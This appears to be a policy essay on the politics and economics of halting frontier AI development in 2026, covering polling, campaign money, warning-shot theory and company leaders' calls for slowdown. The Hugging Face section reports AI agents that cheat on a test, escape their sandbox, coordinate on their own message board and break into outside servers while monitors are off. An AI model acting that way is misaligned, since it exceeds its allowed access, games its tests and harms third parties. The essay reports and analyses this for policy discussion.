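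Most opponents of data centres were not trying to stop superintelligence either. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, in which 65% opposed having a data centre nearby. Asked for their reasons, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% mentioned distrust of AI or its industry. Opposition may have grown during the year, because the Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49% against and 21% in favour in February and March. But 30% of the people in that survey were neutral, so the two figures are hard to compare.

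Still, the AI Policy Institute's survey suggests the objections go beyond noise and water. In it, 57% wanted to ban a data centre from their area when the alternative was one with no AI rules, but only 38% did when the alternative came with safety rules for the AI inside and help for displaced workers. These measures would not make a data centre quieter or its electricity cheaper, so some of the opposition must be about AI itself, or about who controls it. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic candidates, said the voters he met were angry because the world seemed to be moving faster and slipping out of their control.

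Polls seem to disagree on how much AI affected votes for Congress. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. But in a post-election survey by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

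Many voters can call an issue a major factor even if few call it the most important, because each voter can have several major factors but only one top issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) is consistent with this: data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important one. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* asks Americans every month to name the country's biggest problem. Up to September 2026, the results had no category for AI. The nearest one, advances in computers and technology, stood at 1%, compared with 26% for the government and 17% for inflation.

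Opposition to data centres probably helped Democrats a little. In the August survey, opponents preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%, and opposition was still linked to preferring the Democrat after adjusting for party, ideology and demographics. That doesn't prove that data centres changed anyone's vote. The cost of living and President Trump's unpopularity mattered far more, according to exit polls from CBS News (2026).

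Politicians noticed anyway. Mills reports that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, co-author of the bill to outlaw superintelligence, called the election results an early tremor of a bigger AI earthquake. His party, the Democrats, will take control of the House in January 2027.

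### Campaign money

Two networks of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited money on elections) fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light national rules. Public First, whose donors included Amodei, wanted stricter ones. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the spending totals.

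| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners among them | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |

Leading the Future's better record is little evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Just before the election, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. These combined totals are only weak evidence about AI money, because the largest cryptocurrency group alone spent $166 million in the whole campaign.

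The two AI networks did oppose each other directly in a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but Leading the Future then lost support from donors. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million gift, and another major donor said he would give no more. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that the industry's spending had also made AI more visible to voters.

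Campaign spending doesn't reliably secure a politician's support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who later supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. The industry has an easier task in Congress, where it only needs to block measures it opposes. An ordinary bill usually needs 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, and a formal treaty needs two thirds of those voting.

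Neither network wants a halt, and both promote AI. Candidates who won with Public First's support may vote for testing and transparency, but their wins don't show that they would vote for a shutdown.

### Is AI's political weight overrated?

In a 2026 online debate about whether a worldwide pause was feasible, one participant argued that people overrate how much AI matters in politics. The participant said that dislike of AI is widespread but shallow, and that AI doesn't appear when Gallup asks about the country's main problems. On this view, voters would punish a politician who seriously damaged the economy or risked a war to pause AI, and the AI laws that win votes will be superficial, such as rules on data centres' water use. The participant thought it may take a shock, such as widespread job losses or a frightening accident, to change voters' priorities quickly.

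The first person to reply said that the trend matters more than the level. A growing number of people in government and in AI companies take the risk of extinction seriously, and some of them are drafting laws. The person also doubted that voters would blame a halt for hurting the economy if they could keep using existing models. Governments do many economically harmful things without losing votes, because the harm is hard to trace.

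Someone else expected AI itself to create the political will, as it takes jobs and starts to seem more like a strange and possibly dangerous person, but worried that the political will would come too late. A system capable of taking over might already be in development by then, leaving no time for a treaty, though perhaps enough for an emergency order from the president.

The midterms mostly support the sceptic on how much the issue matters to voters. Voters did limit data centres, but mainly through local measures that do not restrict frontier AI. The replies to the sceptic look stronger on whether the issue is starting to matter more. Ohio's Senate campaign shows how quickly a candidate can use it: Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and won the seat. In Georgia, Senator Jon Ossoff used a victory speech to attack technology billionaires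 for building bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction.

Worry about jobs could make AI matter to voters sooner than fear of extinction. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found that in early October half of American adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. That was already slightly more than the 48% who were very concerned about people being unable to find work, though well below the 74% for petrol and energy prices. But people who lose their jobs to AI may ask for retraining or limits on layoffs, and a government could provide both while companies went on building stronger models.

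### Who would lose money

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, by Bloomberg's count. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The first four companies together plan to invest up to about $740 billion in 2026, compared with $410 billion in 2025. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $100 billion a year, according to the writer Benjamin Todd. Spending on this scale makes sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

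The national economy depends on the boom much less than investors do. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money is spent on imports. Including the effect of the stock market boom brings this to 0.6%, or about four months of growth at 2% a year. A halt would hurt the economy, but on these figures the loss of construction would not by itself cause a depression.

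A simple example shows why shareholders would suffer more. Suppose an AI company will make a profit of $10 billion next year and investors want a return of 10% a year. If they expect its profit to grow by 6% a year for ever, the company is worth $10 billion / (0.10 − 0.06), or $250 billion. If a halt keeps its profit at $10 billion for ever, the company is worth $10 billion / 0.10, or $100 billion. Its shareholders would lose 60% of the value of their shares even if the company kept all its customers.

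Many of those shareholders never chose to invest in AI. Pension funds often hold shares in proportion to the size of each company, so as AI companies have grown, the average pension has come to depend on them more. Lenders have also financed data centres that customers will need years to pay for. A halt would hurt chip makers more than software companies, because businesses could keep using the models they already have, but Nvidia earns most of its money from selling new chips. Lower chip sales would also reduce exports from Taiwan and South Korea.

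Local governments also come to depend on the growth. The city council of Clarksville, Arkansas, authorised up to $50 billion in bonds to equip a data centre and up to another $5 billion to buy land, and agreed to take payments from the developers in place of taxes. The developer usually repays bonds like these, but the city would still lose income if the project failed. Residents collected enough signatures to force a referendum. In Ohio, the Chamber of Commerce's research foundation counts $40 billion of past and planned investment up to 2030, which gives state politicians a reason to resist voters who want limits.

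### The autumn fall in AI shares

AI shares fell in the autumn. The Nasdaq dropped 5.5% on 5 November, two days after the midterms. An index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns and whether the Democrats' victory would slow the building of data centres.

Shareholders have less to lose from a halt if the share price has already fallen. If expectations of slower growth had already cut the value of the company in the example by a quarter, from $250 billion to about $188 billion, a halt would cost its shareholders another $88 billion instead of $150 billion. Some companies might welcome a rule that let them stop an expensive race without falling behind. A weaker industry also has less to spend on elections.

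But governments tend to protect an industry in trouble when many jobs and loans depend on it, and few would want to impose a halt during a financial crisis. Days after the midterms, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad, which suggests that he still wanted more construction at home. Congress was already arguing about a rescue. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that House progressives introduced a resolution on 29 October against bailing out AI companies if the boom collapsed.

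So far there are more signs of protection than of weaker opposition, but two months is too short to tell. The public may be less protective than the president, since Pew found only 21% of adults very concerned about the stock market. Pew asked before the worst of the fall, though, and people might care more once it reached their pensions or employers. Much would depend on timing, because a halt after a crash would have less value left to destroy, and people would blame a halt just before a crash for causing it.

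### Making a halt cheaper

If a halt allowed existing models to keep running, most people and businesses that use AI would keep their tools, and AI companies would keep charging for them. Some companies' profits could even rise, because they would no longer spend money training better models. If the company in the example saved $5 billion a year this way and kept all of it, its value after a halt would be $150 billion instead of $100 billion. Competition would probably reduce that gain, because rivals with equally good models that nobody could improve would have to compete on price.

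Owners of finished data centres might do better still. National Law Review notes early signs that local limits are making existing sites more valuable, because they will face less new competition. An international halt could have the same effect if demand for existing models kept growing, so their owners might oppose it less than chip makers or companies that have just borrowed to build. The hardwired pause would also win over some chip makers by letting them sell chips that can only run approved models.

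Phasing in a halt helps shareholders only a little. If the halt in the example began after five years, and profit grew normally until then, the company would be worth about $121 billion on the day of the announcement. Its shareholders would lose 52% instead of 60%, because they had paid mainly for profits expected in the distant future. A delay helps construction workers and towns more, because it gives them time to find other income. But it also gives AI companies five more years to build stronger models, which could defeat the purpose of the halt. Governments could avoid this by stopping large training runs immediately while winding down chip orders and construction slowly.

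A government is unlikely to repay trillions of dollars in lost share value, but it could compensate selectively by paying for cancelled chip orders, guaranteeing some pensions or replacing payments that a town would lose. When Germany decided in 2020 to end coal power by 2038, it agreed to pay the operators of its brown-coal plants €4.35 billion. A similar offer for AI would be unpopular in the United States if it looked like a bailout of billionaires, so money for workers and towns would be easier to defend than money for companies.

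### What voters would allow

American voters would probably accept a halt but are less likely to demand one. Few of them rank AI as their most important issue, so a president who wanted an agreement would have to start without much public pressure. Most people say they would favour an agreement, provided it looked like a demand for proof of safety and left their chatbots working. Leaders also have more room to act because few people vote on the issue, though that room would shrink quickly if a halt raised unemployment or caused large losses in pension funds.

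The economic design of a halt is at least as important as further persuasion. The evidence is fairly good that voters would support a condition on superintelligence, but much weaker that they would accept a visible cost for it. It is weakest on whether Americans would accept limits on their own companies in return for the same limits in China, which is the part of a halt that matters most abroad. The AI Policy Institute found 55% support for coordinating safety standards with allies, and 72% of Republicans wanted export controls on AI to adversaries, but it did not ask about reciprocal limits.

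## Do accidents change what governments will accept?

Many supporters of a halt expect politics to change only after a "warning shot", meaning an accident or demonstration that shows a danger without causing the full catastrophe. Disasters have changed laws, sometimes within months. But governments have usually adopted measures that somebody had already prepared, and these were often much narrower than the disaster seemed to demand. The events of 2026 are a first test of whether governments respond to AI accidents in the same way.

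### Why only some disasters change policy

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy to argue that a big policy change needs three things, which usually develop separately. Officials must recognise a problem, specialists must have a workable proposal ready, and political conditions must be favourable, perhaps because of an election or a shift in public mood. He called the short period when all three coincide a policy window.

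A policy window may close because the public loses interest, the officials who cared move to other jobs, or a government takes a small step and people feel that the problem is being dealt with. That leaves little time to invent a policy, so those who succeed are often people who have promoted the same proposal for years and now present it as the answer to the new problem. This is why Perry and Uuk (2019), in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, wanted researchers on AI risk to study how governments make policy as well as which policies they should adopt.

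Another political scientist, Thomas Birkland, asked why some disasters change policy and others don't. His *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. Earthquakes changed policy because scientists and engineers had organised to explain each one and ask for specific measures. Hurricanes also did enormous damage, but no comparable group existed for them, so Congress learned less from them. After nuclear accidents, organised supporters and opponents of nuclear power each found support for what they already believed.

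AI is closer to nuclear power in this respect. If a serious accident happens, it will be one that some people have long predicted, despite a group with far more money calling such predictions exaggerated.

### Thalidomide and Chernobyl

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve the drug, so for the United States it was mostly a warning shot. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, but his reform bill had stalled and opponents had weakened it. On 15 July 1962 the Washington Post told Kelsey's story. Less than three months later, Congress had passed a stronger version of the bill and President Kennedy had signed it.

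The law did not fit the disaster very well. Its main new rule made companies prove that a drug works, and thalidomide did work as a sedative. Kelsey had already blocked it on safety grounds under the old law. The disaster saved the parts of Kefauver's bill that sounded like protection from bad drugs, but Congress still left out the part that most threatened the industry's profits, a plan to lower drug prices by weakening patents.

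The Chernobyl nuclear reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The first requires countries to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the second sets out how countries can ask for and give help.

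Five months is very fast for a treaty, and much of that speed was due to earlier preparation. Both Cold War blocs already belonged to the IAEA, which had staff who understood reactors and could draft treaties. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the agency had also published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. That accident had not itself led to a treaty, because almost no radiation escaped and no other country was harmed.

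But the conventions did not require anyone to close a reactor, or even to make one safer. Italy gave up nuclear power after a referendum in 1987, but most countries with reactors kept them, and the last reactor at Chernobyl ran until 2000. The Soviet Union gave up little by accepting a duty to report accidents, especially after it had been embarrassed by getting caught hiding one. The United States and China would give up far more by halting frontier AI, so Chernobyl is better evidence that governments would accept an AI accident hotline than that they would accept a shutdown.

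### The Mythos decision

The first warning of 2026 was a demonstration by Anthropic, which announced on 7 April that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public, but gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software first.

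The delay was meant to be temporary. In a later update, Anthropic wrote that it was working as fast as it could to safely release models this powerful, but that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had good enough safeguards yet.

The US government took the demonstration seriously. Miotti's June article in Persuasion reports that General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, confirmed that Mythos had broken into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. In May the White House invited AI executives to watch President Trump sign an order on testing such models, then cancelled the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted".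 Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Trump signed a weaker order on 2 June. The draft had invited companies to give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other partners, and the final text cut this to 30 days. Both versions were voluntary, and the signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. On 1 June, the European Commission had confirmed its own agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land (2026).

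On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government acted much more forcefully. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff, so the company had to switch both models off for everyone (Fortune, 2026). The government relaxed the controls on 30 June after working with the company, according to Fortune. An alarmed government can evidently take a frontier model out of use overnight, but in this case it was acting to keep a powerful tool from foreigners, and training could continue.

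### The Hugging Face incident

In July OpenAI tested how well several models could break into software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to cheat on the test, and nobody had told them to attack anyone.

Chris Painter, president of the non-profit evaluator METR, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, meaning copies of the models that each work on a task. Roughly 1,200 joined a message board that agents had improvised, and about 700 took part in the break-in, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code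 on 41 Hugging Face servers and read 956 secrets, such as passwords, in OpenAI's own systems. Some agents refused to join in.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own models four days later and said so publicly on 21 July. It might have caught the problem much earlier, because in late May one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) also concedes that OpenAI's current monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but the company's monitors were not running on these tests.

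### What the incident changed

A good deal happened in the ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, but some of it was coming anyway.

| Response in 2026 | Date | How far the incident explains it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training and holds back its largest planned run | July and August | Mostly |
| House bill to require shutdown mechanisms for AI models | 23 July | Partly; its sponsors also cited the June export controls |
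| Open letter from AI companies' employees | 28 July | Partly; it was mainly about AI systems that automate AI research |
| Federal framework for testing models before release | Early August | Hardly; the June order had set a 60-day deadline |
| Senate investigation and hearing | 9 and 30 September | Mostly |
| White House accord with six companies | 29 September | Partly; it followed a whole run of incidents |
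| Agreement on a US–China channel for AI incidents | September | Little; the White House was already exploring one after Mythos |

The clearest effects were inside the industry. On 26 August OpenAI reported that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, was still on hold. In September it asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Amodei cited the incident and recursive self-improvement as his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

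People in Congress used the incident to promote proposals they already had, much as Kingdon would have expected. The bill on shutdown mechanisms appeared two days after OpenAI's disclosure (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*), so its sponsors had probably begun work on it earlier. Representative Jay Obernolte used the incident to argue for more money for the government's AI testing centre (FedScoop, *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*). After Anthropic separately disclosed that its own models had broken out of test environments, Representative Lori Trahan urged Congress to pass her and Obernolte's oversight bill.

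Senator Josh Hawley, who led the Senate investigation, had called for mandatory evaluation of advanced models at the time of the June order, when he was promoting a bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal to require it (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). The incident gave him a stronger example and a hearing.

It is harder to tell whether the break-in prompted the Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence. Sanders announced the bill in early September, seven weeks after the disclosure. That same week, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of caring more about beating competitors than about safety. Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* suggests that lawmakers were reacting to both the resignation and the break-in.

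The White House changed its position least. On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord at a meeting with Trump. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to see that problems get fixed. The accord contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as making self-regulation Washington's official response to the series of safety failures.

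The accord may be a small step that ends the chance for stronger action. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled. The government's most forceful action of the year came before the July incident, when officials made a company switch off its model because they feared foreigners would use it. After the incident, in which models acted against their developer's wishes, officials asked companies to police themselves.

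### Why a warning shot may fail

People can draw different lessons from the same accident. OpenAI first described the break-in as an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised better containment and monitoring (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thought it proved the need for openness and for giving every defender broad access to AI, which is nearly the opposite of a halt. Five weeks later OpenAI was calling the incident a "warning shot" that pointed to a possible loss of control, but by then many people probably saw it as another hacking story. Miotti thinks something similar happened with Mythos, which the government treated as a dangerous cyberweapon and built defences against, while missing the risk from AI that nobody controls.

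People can also blame an accident on one company. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, stresses that OpenAI chose what to build, how to test it and which safeguards to leave off. Branch wants binding rules for the whole industry, but a reader could as easily conclude that only OpenAI was careless. That conclusion is hard to defend because Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during tests. Amodei warned against drawing it, and asked every frontier company to act as though the incident had happened to it.

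Blaming a company also leads people to favour remedies aimed at it. A legal group sued OpenAI on 29 September to stop its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. At the hearing the next day, Hawley wanted companies to pay for the damage their systems cause. Liability could make companies more careful about break-ins, but it works much less well for a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or leaves nobody to sue.

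Some also argue for racing harder. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it called the model's abilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if America did. On the day of the accord, Trump insisted that the United States could not slow down out of fear, according to Calea Europeană's *Marile companii americane din domeniul AI au semnat la Casa Albă* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly controls its internet, would let rogue agents operate unchecked. That is a good reason to expect China to regulate how companies use AI, but a weaker reason to expect it to stop training better models.

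An accident that makes AI look both more dangerous and more powerful can leave a government still preferring to race. In the earlier illustration, a government becomes willing to stop alongside its rival once it puts the risk above 25%, so an accident that raises its estimate from 20% to 30% should be enough. But the same accident may convince it that AI is far more powerful than it had thought. If that doubles the value it places on winning and on a shared halt, while its view of how bad a catastrophe would be stays the same, the threshold rises to 33%, which is above its new estimate of the risk.

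The warning might also come too late. In September, Amodei feared that a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as the July one, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluator Apollo Research, told senators that companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. Ten weeks passed between the first message on the agents' board in May and OpenAI's disclosure, and another ten before the Senate hearing. If AI progress keeps speeding up, a response this slow could come several generations after the systems that caused the alarm.

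Later warnings may also be harder to interpret. Investigators could reconstruct the July incident in detail partly because the agents had written out much of their reasoning in words people could follow. Hobbhahn said researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in ways humans could not fully understand, and that nobody had a reliable solution. One campaigner imagines an AI that lets thousands of intensive-care patients die. In this scenario, hospitals first blame power cuts and faulty software, and by the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or stopped paying attention.

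Even a well-understood near miss can reassure people, because nothing terrible happened. The essay *The AI Safety community* describes a related problem for campaigners. If they call every minor incident a warning shot, politicians will stop listening, but if they wait for a major one, it may be too late to act.

### Preparing for the next accident

Kefauver already had a bill and the IAEA already had guidelines, so both could turn a few months of alarm into law. Supporters of a halt therefore have good reason to write a treaty before they need it. A government that decided during a crisis to halt AI development would have to settle the limit on training runs, the rules for inspectors and the treatment of existing models within weeks. It would make fewer mistakes if experts had already debated these details for years. The June export controls, for example, were improvised, and their wording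 forced a company to cut off its American customers in order to keep out foreigners.

A draft alone is not enough, though. Four researchers wrote MIRI's 2025 draft treaty, whereas the IAEA's guidelines came from a body that the rival governments had already joined. American and Chinese officials would need to become familiar with the draft, object to it and suggest changes without committing their governments to anything, and then keep revising it as AI advances.

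Even the criteria for when the two governments should consult each other are still being designed. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that organisations still define an AI incident in very different ways. It also found no earlier work that had tested such criteria against real incidents to see whether they would have flagged them. If the two governments agreed in advance which events would call for an urgent meeting, they would find it harder to explain away an awkward incident.

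Preparing only modest measures is risky because governments in a hurry tend to adopt what is ready. If the only finished documents are a hotline agreement and a testing framework, governments will probably adopt just those after a disaster. Plans for a halt need to be at least as well prepared as plans for milder measures.

Some campaigners dislike relying on accidents because it is callous to hope for people to die so that a treaty becomes easier, and because the first serious loss of control might also be the last. Winter and Bullock argue more generally in *Radical Optionality* that governments will probably be too late for a proportionate response if they start building their capacity to act only once the risks are unmistakable. Miotti urged governments in September to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot", in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent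 AI While We Still Can* (2026).

These critics can point out that concern about AI grew quickly in 2026 without any mass casualties. They add that AI threatens politicians' own lives, which most past disasters did not, so leaders who understood the danger might act on argument alone. Nuclear weapons are a discouraging precedent. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed to abolish them, could not agree on the terms, and spent the next four decades building tens of thousands.

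The objection to waiting for an accident is right, but preparing is still worthwhile. People who already understand what a loss of control would look like are more likely to recognise one, so explaining the danger now is useful whether or not an accident comes. So are drafting and negotiating.

Campaigners have much less influence over the political conditions at the time of an accident. When dozens of public interest groups asked Congress to investigate the July incident, FedScoop doubted that the Republicans who controlled both houses would act on a request from liberal-leaning organisations. Democrats have since won the House in the November midterms, so the next accident may bring tougher hearings. But the same president would still be in office, and no agreement with China could go ahead without him.

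## Why did AI company leaders ask for a slower pace, and can companies slow down by themselves?

A president who wanted to limit AI would now find some of the companies asking for limits, which was not true at the start of 2026. In January, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the method for building powerful AI is so simple that somebody will use it wherever there is enough data and compute. He also argued that even if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would continue, because AI is worth so much to them and nobody could enforce a deal.

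That same month Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if the others joined. Amodei thought nobody could meet that condition, so the two men disagreed less than it seems.

### From the June report to the July letter

Anthropic's position shifted in stages. In June it published a report on recursive self-improvement and promised to bring governments, researchers and rival companies together to determine whether a coordinated slowdown could work, according to Scientific American. A few days later, Amodei wrote that Trump's order on voluntary testing should make tests compulsory, including tests for loss of control and automated AI research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported.

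The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) followed in late July, with 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier companies. It warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need, but it did not ask anyone to slow down.

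That distinction helped the letter attract senior people who disagree about whether and when a slowdown will be necessary. The signatories include Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* cites a count in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed, while xAI was absent. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, though OpenAI said only that it expected the world would need to slow AI "at some point in the future".

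### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, citing recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that slowing down for safety in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, but that researchers could now use the time well.

He proposed three steps, which need not happen in order. First, each frontier company would give embedded evaluators from outside the company access like an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Third, the democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, limited to what they could verify.

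He ruled out a halt to training, and he wanted the democracies, in the second step, to slow by no more than their lead over China. Otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead, so he wanted to keep that lead as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he favoured: restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a rival's model.

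Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Elon Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right", which did not commit xAI to anything.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, moved from what companies should do to what Congress should require. The essay appeared on 30 November and outlines five principles, which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) and Common Dreams describe:

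1. Companies would assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, as well as before selling it. They would report serious incidents publicly.
2. A government agency or licensed outside body would test and audit models, and the regulator could block a dangerous one.
3. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
4. A speed limit would keep recursive self-improvement from running without people in the loop.
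5. Companies would have to meet set safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. A company that follows them should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness, according to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). But Amodei still rejects a pause.

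The speed limit is the most original of the five. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic already waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help with research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which could be extended.

To see roughly what such a wait would do, suppose a company needs 120 days of research at its present speed to produce a better model, and each new model doubles the speed of research once the company is allowed to use it. The company keeps using older models for research during the wait.

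| Wait before a new model may help | Time from the first new model to the fifth |
|---|---|
| None | About 110 days |
| 14 days | About 140 days |
| 60 days | 210 days |
| 90 days | 240 days |

A 60-day wait nearly doubles the time available for studying these models, but it doesn't stop the acceleration. The gap between one model and the next still shrinks from 90 days to 30, because models that have completed the wait speed up research while newer ones are held back. Real training runs also take time, which would slow the whole process, and each model may speed up research by far less than a doubling. But if research speed does double with each model, the regulator's power to extend the wait will matter more than the length Congress first chooses.

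### How far did Amodei's view change?

In less than eight months, Amodei went from calling a substantial slowdown untenable to demanding one. He had not withdrawn his main argument from January. He still expected China to overtake democracies that slowed too much, and a deal with Beijing had not become much easier to enforce. But he now saw more danger in going fast and more use for extra time, so he became willing to give up some of the American lead.

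People often call a policy infeasible when they mean that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. That judgement can change quickly when the danger looks greater. So there is reason to be sceptical when Amodei now calls a pause infeasible, particularly since he also calls it undesirable and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His opinion also affects how feasible a halt is, because one would be easier to negotiate if the heads of the leading companies told governments that they wanted it.

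Still, he changed his mind only about a slowdown that would last months and let his company keep selling its products. A halt of ten years or more would hurt Anthropic much more, and it would need the consent of people who have not changed their minds, including Trump, who rejected "brakes" two weeks after the September essay.

### OpenAI's limits and perplexity

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed people, and those limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards to pass each threshold, and the test for the first should be whether people can still monitor the model. They wrote that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and did not ask for a halt.

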